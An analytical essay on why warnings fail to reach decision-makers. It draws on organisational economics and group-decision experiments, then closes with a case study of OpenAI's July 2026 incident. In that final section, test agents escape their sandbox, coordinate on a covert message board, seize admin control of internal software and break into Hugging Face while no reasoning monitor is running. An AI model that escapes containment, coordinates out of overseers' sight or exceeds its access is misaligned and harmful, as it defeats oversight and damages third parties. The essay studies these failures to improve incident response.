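Both economists were writing mainly about governments, and Tullock believed that profit and loss keep private companies disciplined. Downs's definition of a bureau, however, can cover part of a company. He excluded General Motors as a whole but said that the public relations department of its Chevrolet division could qualify if no market put a value on its work. A safety team at an AI developer could qualify for the same reason, since sales show whether customers like a model but not whether a warning about it was correct.

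Extra ranks do not always stop a warning. Brookings' *Big Bureaucracy* reports that the top four grades of official at the US Department of Energy grew from 10 layers and 56 senior executives in 1979 to 18 layers and 143 executives by 1998. That winter the press reported espionage at Los Alamos, the department's nuclear weapons laboratory. Many people in Washington had already been told about the laboratory's weaknesses, but it was hard to find anyone who could be held responsible for them. The extra layers seem to have led more to inaction than to warnings being lost on the way up.

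### A worked illustration

Some invented numbers show how these losses combine. Suppose that each rank independently passes a warning on with probability q, so the warning gets through n ranks with probability qⁿ. Suppose also that the warning makes sense only when someone combines it with two fragments from other units, each of which arrives with probability 0.5. The table uses q = 0.7.

| What has to happen | Calculation | Probability |
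|---|---|---|
| Warning passes five ranks | 0.7⁵ | 0.17 |
| Warning passes two ranks | 0.7² | 0.49 |
| Warning arrives by at least one of two independent five-rank routes | 1 − (1 − 0.17)² | 0.31 |
| Both fragments arrive from other units | 0.5² | 0.25 |
| Warning passes two ranks and both fragments arrive | 0.49 × 0.25 | 0.12 |
| The same, with perfect sharing between units | 0.49 × 1 | 0.49 |
| The same, with perfect passing between ranks | 1 × 0.25 | 0.25 |

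Adding a second route through five ranks helps less than removing three of the ranks. The five-rank organisation would need four independent routes to do better than the two-rank one. Raising each manager's reliability, q, from 0.7 to 0.87 improves the five-rank chain as much as removing three ranks does.

The best repair depends on the number of ranks. With two ranks, perfect sharing between units raises the chance of success from 12 to 49 percent, while perfect passing between ranks raises it only to 25 percent. With five ranks, perfect passing is the better repair because it raises the chance from 4 to 25 percent, while perfect sharing raises it only to 17 percent. If an instruction then has to travel back down through the same ranks with the same odds, it arrives only 24 percent of the time with two ranks and 3 percent with five, even if the warning did not have to be pieced together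 from fragments.

The table's results depend heavily on the assumption that managers act independently. Managers might instead all respond to the same pressure, such as a launch date, so that either all of them pass the warning on or none does. The warning would then have a 0.7 chance of getting through any number of ranks, and a second route under the same pressure would add nothing. Real managers are probably somewhere between these two cases, which would make long chains less harmful and backup channels less useful than the table suggests.

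The example also treats a warning as either intact or lost, although managers often only soften it, and it leaves out the leader's decision about whether to act. Most importantly, it omits false alarms. Suppose staff raise 100 concerns, of which one is right (the same proportion as in the early reports of missiles in Cuba), and each rank passes on a false alarm with probability 0.4. About one false alarm reaches the leader through five ranks, compared with about 16 through two. The flatter organisation is almost three times as likely to deliver the true warning, but its leader has to find it among far more false ones.

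Adding people doesn't remove this difficulty. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, discusses an engineering theorem that enough unreliable parts can make a completely reliable system. He says it does not carry over to organisations because complete reliability needs an infinite number of parts, and because people also make mistakes when they communicate, so each additional person can spread errors as well as catch them.

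### When the adviser and the decision-maker want different things

All of this assumes that a warning is informative once it arrives. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that it may not be, even when the adviser speaks directly to the decision-maker.

In the simplest version of the model, the size of a danger is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The adviser knows the number, but the decision-maker does not and has to choose a level of precaution on the same scale. The decision-maker wants the precaution to match the danger, while the adviser wants it to be higher by an amount b, the bias. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen precaution and the one they wanted. What the adviser says has no direct effect on his loss, and the decision-maker cannot check it.

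Under these conditions, she cannot rely on exact reports. If she believed them, an adviser who saw a danger of 0.40 would report a slightly higher one, and she would learn to discount whatever he said. She can believe a report that gives only a range, because to exaggerate he would have to move up to the next range, which may produce far more precaution than even he wants. In equilibrium he therefore reports only which of several ranges the danger falls in.

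The number of ranges depends on the bias. At the boundary between two ranges the adviser must be indifferent between the two reports, and the decision-maker responds to each report with the midpoint of its range. Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT lecture slides, works out the boundary condition, which implies that each range must be 4b wider than the one below it. If the narrowest range has width w, the widths of N ranges add up to Nw + 2N(N − 1)b, and this must equal 1. Since w has to be positive, N ranges are possible only if

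2N(N − 1)b < 1.

With b = 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so the adviser can convey at most three different messages. With b = 0.25, even two ranges give exactly 1, which is not less than 1. At that bias or above, nothing he says is informative. (The original proof that such equilibria exist contained errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected. The theorem itself was right.)

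The three messages at b = 0.05 differ in precision, covering the ranges from 0 to 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47, and from 0.47 to 1. An engineer known to be slightly more cautious than the chief executive can describe small dangers quite precisely, but has only one message for everything in the worse half of the scale. The pattern is reversed for a manager who wants less precaution than the chief executive. The manager's alarm is precise and believable, but "it's fine" covers more than half of all cases.

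Conflicting interests can therefore make a warning ineffective even when it crosses only one rank. The chief executive may hear every word and still have no reason to change the plan, so non-response can occur without carelessness. The model also allows this outcome when the bias is small. If a decision-maker ignores every report, her adviser has no reason to make the reports informative, and she is then right to ignore them. Both would be better off with informative reports, so the problem is partly one of trust.

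The model is too pessimistic about warnings that come with evidence. A test log that the chief executive can check is not cheap talk, and most engineers presumably find lying harder than the adviser in the model does. Having more than one adviser can also help. Wolitzky describes a case in which two advisers see the same danger, and the decision-maker can get both to tell the truth by responding to any disagreement with an action they both dislike. He concedes that such an action may not exist in practice. Still, a second channel can help check the first, even if the first always delivers its messages.

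Subordinates may also withhold information from their boss out of loyalty. *Why organizations fail* (Garicano and Rayo, 2015) uses the Crawford and Sobel model to explain the cover-up of a trading scandal in London. It then adds a model in which an employee hides compromising information to protect the boss from the consequences of knowing it.

### Flat organisations and divided ones

Wilensky, Tullock and Downs would all expect a flat organisation to lose less information on the way up. Wilensky's ideal was flat "with a bulge in the middle", meaning plenty of well-informed specialists and potential managers. But Downs's work also suggests a drawback. Nautilus Institute's *Axiom 6* (1999) cites his observation that an official can hear from fewer people as their messages get longer, so leaders with many direct subordinates must ask for short messages or leave some people unheard. Crawford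 and Sobel's model predicts no gain from removing ranks unless the people who remain have interests closer to the leader's.

Wilensky's account predicts that when an organisation is divided into many units, they will hoard information. Downs expected units to fight over territory or, if nobody made them coordinate, to ignore each other to avoid the fight. Tullock thought some tasks needed more coordination than any hierarchy large enough to perform them could achieve, and he advised against creating organisations that depend on that much coordination. In the worked illustration, improving how well ranks pass on information can't raise the chance of success above 0.25 if sharing between units stays the same.

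Crawford and Sobel's model includes only two people and their interests, not their ranks, so it applies just as well between units. Teams with the same goal can tell each other everything, but teams whose managers reward them for different things may not believe each other. Garicano and Rayo say the FBI's decentralisation suited ordinary crime-fighting but crucially led to the failure before September 11, because it drew agents away from working together on broader patterns. Their account doesn't explain what happened to the Phoenix memo, whose author did look for a broader pattern.

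## Experiments and surveys on sharing facts and passing on bad news

Psychologists have tested both losses that Wilensky traced to specialisation and hierarchy, mostly in separate studies. Some gave small groups scattered facts to combine, and others observed how people handled news that somebody would not want to hear.

### The hidden profile

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Stasser and Titus asked 228 psychology students at Miami University in Ohio to choose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. The students first read about the candidates alone and then met in groups of four. Each candidate had 16 attributes, such as a hobby or a position on visiting hours in the dormitories, which other students had rated beforehand. Candidate A was clearly the best, with eight good attributes, four neutral and four bad, while B and C each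 had four good, eight neutral and four bad.

Some groups received all of this information. In the others, every fact appeared in at least one member's description, but each member read a misleading selection. In one version, each member saw all four of A's bad points but only two of his eight good ones, and all four of B's good points but only one of his four bad ones. B looked better to each of them, although they could have shared what they had read and discovered that A was better. In another version, two members read descriptions that favoured B and two read descriptions that favoured C. Psychologists call this kind of arrangement a hidden profile. Stasser and Titus warned everyone that the other members might have facts they lacked.

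| What members had read | Preferred A before discussion | Preferred A after discussion | Groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the facts | 67% | 85% | 83% of 18 |
| Partial facts favouring B | 25% | 20% | 24% of 21 |
| Partial facts favouring B or C | 21% | 17% | 12% of 17 |

Seven of the 38 groups with partial facts, or 18 percent, chose A, the best candidate, and slightly fewer members across the 38 groups preferred him after discussion than before. All seven groups started with at least two members who already liked A. Stasser and Titus had expected the groups divided between B and C to argue more and so bring out more facts, but these groups did no better than the rest.

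Shared facts dominate discussion partly because more people can bring them up. If anyone who knows a fact has a 30 percent chance of remembering and mentioning it, a fact known to only one member has a 30 percent chance of coming up, while one known to all four has a 76 percent chance (1 − 0.7⁴). People also tend to recall and argue for whatever supports their current choice. After the discussion, members of the groups with partial facts remembered more of the winner's good points than before, although most of them had read those points before they met. They did not remember significantly more of his bad points, which they most needed to learn from each other.

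The result held up well in a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned more shared facts than unshared ones, with a very large gap of about two standard deviations. Groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups with full information. Meeting in person rather than by computer made no difference.

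Students choosing an imaginary president have little reason to try hard, and they may reasonably disagree about what makes a good president. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008) removed both problems by paying participants for good decisions and giving them all the same preferences, but most groups still chose the worse option.

### When everyone has heard the facts

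Sharing every fact may not be enough for people to make the right choice. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt had people working alone read partial information about job candidates, and then a record of a discussion in which a group had exchanged all the facts. Those whose first information was misleading hardly ever chose the best candidate, even though they now had all the facts. They seem to have given more weight to facts that fitted their first choice. John, the CIA official on loan to the FBI, may have made a similar mistake when he read about Hazmi's flight with Southeast Asia in mind.

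*Process gains in group decision making* attributes groups' failures more to bringing out too few facts than to a bias towards shared ones. Both explanations could be right, but they suggest different remedies. A longer or better-run meeting should help a group that has not brought out enough facts. It would help much less if people have already made up their minds, and they might need to hand the decision to somebody who has not yet formed a view.

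The members of these groups sat in one room, shared a goal and had no rule against talking. The experiments are therefore a poor model of the New York meeting in June 2001, where Dave believed he was not authorised to answer the agents' questions. They are a better model of the Mukhtar case or the Christmas Day bombing attempt, in which analysts had access to the relevant reports but did not combine them. Secrecy and rivalry presumably add to the loss of information that occurred even among people trying to cooperate.

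### Bad news between strangers

In 1970, Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named the reluctance to pass on bad news the MUM effect, for "keeping mum about undesirable messages". According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, Rosen and Tesser wanted to rule out other reasons for silence, such as a grudge against the recipient or an expected punishment. Their participants learned that somebody had telephoned with good or bad news for another person who was due to arrive. Participants were more willing to tell that person what kind of news it was when the news was good.

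*Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979) reports the same effect outside the laboratory. Researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. When the message was important, people forwarded a larger share of the cards with good news than of those with bad news in every city except Madrid. When the message was unimportant, whether the news was good or bad made no difference. The finders had never met the recipients and had little reason to fear for their own careers, so some reluctance exists even without a hierarchy.

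People may hold back bad news partly out of kindness. *It's More Than Self-Presentation* reports an experiment with 309 people who had good or bad news to give to someone who contacted them in person, by text message or by email. They were more reluctant to give bad news than good news, whichever channel the other person used. The authors thought this fitted a private fear of upsetting the recipient better than a wish to look good. If so, putting a warning in writing will not by itself make it easier to send.

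### Bad news for the boss

In three laboratory experiments in 1974, Charles O'Reilly and Karlene Roberts compared what people passed up to a superior, down to a subordinate and across to a colleague. Both the direction of the message and the sender's trust in the recipient affected what people sent. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, cite other research from the same period in which subordinates played down negative information when reporting upward. That research suggests that people filter information most when they want promotion and distrust their supervisor, as Downs's account of climbers would predict, although the evidence is inconsistent.

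Milliken and her colleagues then interviewed 40 full-time employees about their own silence. They recruited the employees, most of whom worked in business and finance, from part-time MBA classes. Of the 40, 34 (85 percent) said they had at least once felt unable to raise a concern they thought was important with their superiors. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking up, and 23 percent said they were not comfortable at all.

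Most interviewees gave more than one reason for their silence. Thirty percent feared a label such as "troublemaker", 27.5 percent feared damaging a relationship, 25 percent thought speaking up would change nothing, and 22.5 percent feared punishment. A fifth did not want to hurt or embarrass someone else. In addition, 32.5 percent mentioned their own junior position or inexperience, and 30 percent mentioned an organisation that was closed to upward communication. Dismissal was therefore only one worry among many. People who depend on colleagues for information and favours can lose a great deal even if they keep their jobs.

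The 85 percent figure counts anyone who had kept silent even once in their career, and it includes silence about pay, personal careers and quarrels with colleagues, none of which is much like a warning of disaster. Problems with how the organisation worked, or ideas for improving it, came up in 35 percent of the interviews, and ethical or fairness issues in 20 percent. The researchers also told the classes what the study was about before asking for volunteers, which may have attracted people with a story to tell. But they thought the figure was more likely to be too low than too high, because MBA students like to see themselves as people who speak up.

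A survey by the consultancy Sirota makes the problem look somewhat smaller. *Bad News Gets Easier* reports that 65 percent of employees surveyed between 2001 and mid-2005 thought it was acceptable to give their bosses bad news, compared with 51 percent a decade earlier. But it is easier to say that giving bad news is acceptable than to give it, and about a third of employees did not say even that.

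Low rank seems to cause some of the silence. Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan ran a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers and one across many industries. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up* reports that people who felt powerless were more likely to withhold concerns and suggestions. According to IEDP's *Why Don’t Employees Speak-Up?*, the effect was much smaller when employees thought their supervisor was open to input. This is useful because a company can change managers' behavior more easily than it can abolish ranks.

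### Whether managers act

Most research on silence examines only whether people speak up, so it measures upward loss and ignores non-response. A few field studies also examine what happens after people speak. Knowledge @ Wharton (2025) describes a project at a Chinese carmaker in which workers gave regular, structured feedback on their managers. Management and morale improved and workers stayed longer, which suggests that the managers responded. The company extended the system to nearly 20,000 workers. The feedback concerned the managers' own conduct, which they could change easily. A request to stop a launch or cancel a product would be a harder test of whether managers respond.

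Fernandez Castro's randomised trial in a large global pharmaceutical company showed that small changes in how managers lead can affect whether employees see their team as a safe place to speak openly. This is encouraging for employees' willingness to speak, but it provides less evidence about what managers do with what they hear.

Experiments on dissent give a reason to measure both whether people speak up and whether others appreciate what they say. Nextgov's *The challenge for bosses* (2013) discusses groups in which one member shared information that would have improved the decision, but the others did not fully appreciate it. An organisation could therefore get everyone to speak up and still lose warnings.

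### Both directions in one organisation

*Voice Flows to and around Leaders* (Detert, Burris and colleagues, 2013) comes closest to measuring vertical and horizontal communication in the same place. The researchers surveyed 801 employees and their managers in 93 branches of nine American credit unions (banks owned by their customers). Employees marked on a list the colleagues and managers to whom they took ideas for improvement. About a year later, senior executives rated each branch's performance.

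Branches did better when more of their own staff took ideas to the manager. Each additional person was associated with a performance rating about a fifth of a standard deviation higher. Branches also did better when employees from other branches brought ideas to their manager, and the simple correlation with performance was stronger (0.43, against 0.24 for the branch's own staff). These employees were crossing the kind of boundary where horizontal failures happen. The paper suggests that they bring less familiar information and think harder before approaching someone else's boss.

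By contrast, branches where more pairs of coworkers exchanged ideas had lower ratings later, as did branches where everyone took ideas to one or two popular colleagues. Detert and colleagues argue that coworkers usually lack the authority to act, so these conversations use up time and spread frustration. The cause could also run the other way, because staff may turn to each other when their manager doesn't listen.

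However, some warnings probably pass between colleagues before they reach a boss. In a separate survey of 117 managers and professionals, the same researchers asked about specific occasions when people had spoken up. Where the researchers could work out the order of events, 46 percent of those who approached their boss had talked to someone else first, usually a coworker. Many wanted to check the idea or strengthen their case.

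The credit union results are not very robust. The associations disappeared when the analysis counted only people who spoke up often, or weighted each connection by how often people used it. The paper concludes that who speaks to whom matters more than how much they say. That may be right, but it would also be reasonable to trust the results less. The survey asked about ideas to attract business and improve service, not about dangers, and the executives rated branches without recording whether managers had adopted any particular idea. Most importantly, the study counted only the ideas that people passed on, so it can't show whether more information was lost between ranks or between branches.

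In interviews by Milliken and colleagues, 26 of the 34 people who had kept quiet indicated that colleagues also knew about the problem and were uncomfortable raising it. In these cases the information had already spread among peers, and only the superiors lacked it. But most of those peers were probably on the same team, so the finding is weak evidence about whether another department would have heard.

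### From students and interviews to real organisations

The figures of 82 percent for groups that missed the best candidate and 85 percent for employees who had kept quiet measure different things, so their closeness doesn't show that the two failures are about equally common. Stasser and Titus arranged the facts to mislead, so their figure shows how groups cope with an unusually difficult distribution of information, not how often organisations face one. Milliken's figure is the proportion of people who could remember keeping quiet at least once, which doesn't tell us what proportion of their concerns they withheld.

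Hidden-profile experiments have a known right answer, and random assignment shows that the distribution of facts caused the failure. Their main weakness is that the participants are often students who have just met. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, gave groups of three a crime to solve. Groups of strangers did best when all the members had the same clues, but groups that included people who knew each other did better when each member had different clues, because they pooled their clues. Experiments with strangers may therefore exaggerate how badly close colleagues share information.

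They may be more accurate about people in different agencies or departments, who are often strangers. Expertise doesn't remove the problem either. *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, a popular summary of the research, describes the same bias among trained decision-makers making diagnoses.

Self-reports come from people with real jobs and bosses, but they leave out anyone who never realised that they had something worth reporting. They also give only the employee's side, for example on whether a manager would have listened. Low reporting figures can also be hard to interpret. Roberto (2022) describes a manufacturer that asked its 3,800 technicians for ideas and heard from 55 in the first six months. Some of the rest were surely keeping good ideas to themselves, as the researchers who studied the company suspected, but others may have had none.

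### Testing the remedies

Appointing someone to argue against the group seems to help with hidden profiles. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed the problem freely. They also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. *Uncovering hidden profiles* warns that the benefit may shrink when the facts are more strongly stacked against the best option. Stasser and Titus's divided groups suggest why, since disagreement between supporters of B and C did not increase support for A. A critic who argues against the favourite still can't supply a fact that only a silent colleague knows.

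Some simpler measures address that problem. According to the popular summary, people mention more of what only they know if someone asks them to recall the relevant facts before the meeting. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, students discussed a murder mystery after being told either that they had enough evidence to identify the killer or that they did not. The groups told they had enough evidence were more likely to name the right suspect. An intelligence agency can ask its analysts to search the files as if they contained the answer, although it can't promise that they do.

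Anonymous channels should help people who fear being labelled, damaging relationships or being punished, which were three of the four most common fears in Milliken's interviews. They do nothing for the quarter of interviewees who thought speaking up was pointless, and little for those who did not want to hurt somebody. Take-up can also be low. In one randomised trial, a firm trained some of its workers to use an anonymous messaging tool, and use rose from almost nothing to about 5 percent. The trained workers trusted the tool more, but not the firm's other channels. There was weak evidence that they were also less likely to quit. Even a rarely used channel could deliver an important warning if someone with authority reads it.

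The evidence for having leaders speak last is indirect. The advice makes sense if subordinates would otherwise copy the boss, and it fits the finding that powerless employees speak more freely to a supervisor who seems open. But Stasser and Titus's groups had no leader, and they still nearly always chose a candidate who started the discussion with at least as much support as any other. Having the leader speak last can't change opinions that members formed before the meeting, and it comes too late for employees who have already decided what is safe to say. Several of Milliken's interviewees had learned to keep quiet by watching what happened to a colleague who spoke up, so a leader's reaction to earlier warnings may matter more than the speaking order.

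## Who knew what at OpenAI before the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had some warning, because its staff had noticed odd behaviour in late May, in late June, and a few days before the intrusion. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, is mostly about the models, but a few passages give dates for what people noticed and what they did next.

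The models were running as agents, each working through its task by itself using software tools. OpenAI was measuring how good they were at hacking, so it had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products. It did not intend the agents to communicate with each other or reach the internet.

### From late May to the restart of the tests

According to OpenAI's report, an agent first sent a message to other agents on May 12, during a training run. Other agents found such messages and added their own, and the exchange grew into an improvised message board on shared internal software. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed that agents had reached the internet without permission. OpenAI did not say which team this was, whom the team told, or whether it thought the matter was serious.

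On June 27 a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test and found that agents were using the shared software as a message board and to move around the network. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

OpenAI gave no reason for this advice. A hacking test is likely to set off security alarms, so the staff may have thought the test was an innocent explanation. But the test did not require the agents to talk to each other. The responders also apparently missed that the agents had taken administrator-level control of the shared software the day before.

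The agents then used the software so heavily that it stopped working late on July 4. An alert the next day led to a second investigation, and this time responders discovered the administrator-level break-in. They took the software offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw the agents had exploited, and started a rebuilt version. On July 6 OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. The hacking tests resumed on July 7.

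These repairs addressed the flaw but not the agents' cooperation. According to OpenAI, the existence of the message board and the significance of the messages were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". By July 5, responders had known about the board for eight days and the internal team for almost six weeks. The rebuild happened to wipe the board, but the agents had made another by July 8.

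An outside supplier heard about the flaw within about a day, but OpenAI's own leaders had still not heard about the message board after eight days. One likely reason is that security teams have an established routine for telling software makers about flaws, while OpenAI seems to have had no comparable routine for reporting agents that cooperate without permission. OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour does not always fit the traditional categories of safety or security incident.

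### The intrusion and its discovery

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13, and nobody at OpenAI noticed. Hugging Face announced a security incident on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the incident had affected any of OpenAI's data.

On July 19 OpenAI's security tool raised another alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test but did not yet connect it with Hugging Face. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and told OpenAI that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI disclosed its responsibility on July 21. Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI by the time OpenAI realised what had happened, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident,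 METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

OpenAI did not say when Hugging Face found the server name. If Hugging Face had it by July 17 and had mentioned it then, OpenAI could have stopped the tests two days earlier. That would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, but the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network after July 13, and stopping the tests might have kept them from gaining full administrator access to one of its research clusters on July 19.

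During the intrusion, there was no warning for anyone to pass on. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, stresses that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert even the researchers running the tests. The company had software monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it mostly used them elsewhere. No such monitor was running on these tests, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a statement accompanying the technical report.

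OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic because, for its review of the incident, OpenAI improved its monitoring methods to recognise the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. A monitor without those improvements might have missed some of the signs.

OpenAI accepted slightly more blame in its statement than in its technical report. In the report it wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the statement it wrote that they "should have", and that the causes of the incident included weaknesses in how it responded to early warning signs and escalated them. The statement is more candid, because the June responders had both the alert and an explanation for it and did not need hindsight to tell their leaders.

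### The two employees' emails

On September 29, 2026, The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the intrusion. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reprints the opening of the article. The employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, either to gauge their capabilities or to keep them secure. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company took no additional security measures.

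The reporters saw the messages, so the story doesn't depend only on what two anonymous employees remember. There was a reasonable case for going ahead with the tests, since delaying them also delays learning how dangerous a model is, and monitoring every test takes computing power. But the executives reportedly gave the release date, not safety, as their reason.

The emails identified a weakness that executives could have checked by asking somebody to list the tests that were running without monitors. That would have taken little more effort than asking the FBI in 2001 what it was doing about al Qaeda. If the executives had responded by extending the monitors to all tests, security staff might have been warned on July 10. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the emails predicted cooperation between agents or an attack on another company.

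A fuller account of the article, published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 as *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), includes OpenAI's response. Spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company was committed to security, took every report or concern seriously, and had internal channels for reporting security problems. He also said that OpenAI recognised it had to move faster, and that it had slowed some of its AI development while it strengthened safety in research and testing.

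Pusateri's point about internal channels does not address the complaint. The two employees easily got their message to executives and received a reply. They lacked an executive willing to delay a test, and another reporting channel would not have given them one.

The two employees told The New York Times that staff had been raising concerns about the tests for months, and that the company had ignored them or acted too slowly. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that some staff had raised concerns about security practices even before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Employees also told The New York Times that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its head of information security, Dane Stuckey, made many of the everyday security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not deeply involved. The accounts do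 not identify the executives who answered the emails, so it is unclear whether anyone passed the warning to Altman.

In July the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into the company's systems. Stuckey complained in a shared chat channel about how far Hacktron had gone to prove it. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid the firm $6,500.

Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that studies security and privacy risks, reported a flaw in September through OpenAI's official programme, where it languished. He then contacted Stuckey and some friends at the company, who responded promptly and got the report to the right engineers. Wardle's obstacle was the official channel rather than unreceptive staff, the opposite of the two employees' problem.

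### The outside assessment

OpenAI invited the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine the incident. Three researchers from the two organisations spent six days at OpenAI and analysed more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' board and about 1,300 records of individual agents' reasoning and actions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

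The assessment covers the agents' actions and does not address what the staff knew. METR says that OpenAI's investigation process and the earlier incidents in training were outside its scope, which excludes the late-May observation. OpenAI set the assessment period to begin on June 26, a day before the alert, but almost all the records the researchers reviewed dated from July 7 or later. The researchers had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out and did not try to confirm it.

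METR disclosed that OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published assessment, but said it had marked every removal that mattered to its conclusions. It also wrote that it had worried about discouraging other AI developers from inviting investigators, and that this had affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing. It stood by its conclusions and praised OpenAI for answering questions and sharing more data on request.

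The chronology of who noticed what therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The parts that embarrass the company are probably reliable, because it had no obvious reason to invent a team that noticed the problem in May or on-call staff who let the test continue in June. Omissions are more of a concern, because OpenAI chose which meetings, messages and decisions to describe, and no outsider has published a check of that selection.

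### Applying the four questions

The table applies the same test to OpenAI as to the leads of 2001. Some answers are guesses, because OpenAI has published little about who reports to whom.

| Warning | Who held it | Who needed it | Did one command the other? | What the recipient could have done | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak monitoring of tests, months before July | Two employees | Executives | Yes | Delayed the tests or extended monitoring to them | Non-response |
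| Message board and internet access, around May 26 | An internal team | Leaders of incident response | Probably not | Cut off the agents' access and examined the training runs | Probably horizontal |
| Message board, June 27 | On-call responders | Leaders of incident response | Probably | Stopped the test and looked for the cause | Upward loss |
| Administrator-level break-in, July 5–6 | Responders | Leaders of incident response | Probably | Kept the tests closed until somebody understood the agents' behaviour | Partial non-response |
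| Intrusion, July 11–13 | Nobody at OpenAI | Security staff | Does not apply | Stopped the tests | Failure of detection, not of warning |
| OpenAI's server name in Hugging Face's investigation | Hugging Face | OpenAI | No | Stopped the tests before July 19 | Horizontal, if Hugging Face had the name by July 17 |
| Suspicious activity, July 19 | Responders | Executives | Yes | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face | None |

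The late-May entry is the least certain. The agents first misbehaved during training, so the people who noticed may well have been researchers with no connection to the security staff, which would make the failure horizontal. If they worked under the leaders of incident response, the failure was vertical. It could also have been both, if the team told neither its own managers nor anyone in security.

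The best opportunity to intervene may also have been in late May. OpenAI reports that the agents behind July's message board were trained while the first board was open, and that their training rewarded some kinds of unauthorised communication. Stopping the test on June 27 would have interrupted one group of agents. Acting in May might have kept the models from developing the habit at all, but only if somebody had understood what the agents were learning.

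The entry for July 5 and 6 is a partial non-response because the leaders did respond to what they knew. They knew that agents under test had seized control of a piece of OpenAI's own software, which was alarming enough on its own. They misjudged this as a flaw to patch, but they did not know about the message board, which was the information that would have helped them most. Similarly, the senior NASA officials who approved the *Challenger* launch had not heard of the engineers' objections.

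Knowledge at OpenAI was also divided, much as it was before the September 11 attacks. Executives had received a general warning that nobody was watching the tests properly, while responders had specific information about agents that were communicating with each other and moving around the network. A responder who had known about the emails might have been slower to assume that somebody else was monitoring the test, and an executive who had heard about the message board would have found it harder to put the release date first. No published account describes anyone who had both pieces of information before July 11.

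The response to the July 19 alert shows that the chain of command could work. Within about a day, responders had begun stopping the tests and had traced the agents' activity to Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the incident the day after that. But by then the agents had already broken into Hugging Face and the company had announced the attack, so nobody had to be persuaded that the matter was serious.

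### OpenAI's plan for incident response

OpenAI's report includes a plan to centralise incident response. The company will list the behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and grade them by severity. It will also specify which teams must take part in a response and who may pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart.

The list of behaviours addresses the loss of warnings on their way up. On June 27, the on-call staff had to judge for themselves whether a message board was worth reporting, and under the new rules they would not have that choice. Bringing in the alignment, safety, security and training teams addresses the horizontal failure that probably occurred in May, when one team may have seen something the others needed to know. Settling who may stop a test also helps, because fewer people have to pass a warning on if the person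 who receives it can act on it.

Monitors now page responders directly. The most important change may be that, for the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, the staff apparently needed a reason to stop the test rather than a reason to let it continue.

This will cause more unnecessary pauses, just as shortening the chain of command let through more false alarms in the worked illustration. Pauses are expensive, and as a release date approaches, responders may feel pressure to judge an alarm false. OpenAI is also working towards automatic shutdown for severe problems. That would remove some of the pressure, but people would still have to decide how sensitive the system should be.

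Nothing in the plan stops executives from going ahead after they hear a warning. OpenAI now requires monitoring in every test or reinforcement learning run that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the intrusion. The two employees would presumably have welcomed this change. A standing rule is harder to set aside than a request from two employees, but OpenAI wrote the rule, and its leaders can presumably change it.

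OpenAI may have been dividing up other safety work while it centralised incident response. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (The Next Web, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and spread the work across existing teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team. If the report is right, the people who assess what a model could do may now work in separate teams, which could create new horizontal gaps even as the plan closes old ones.

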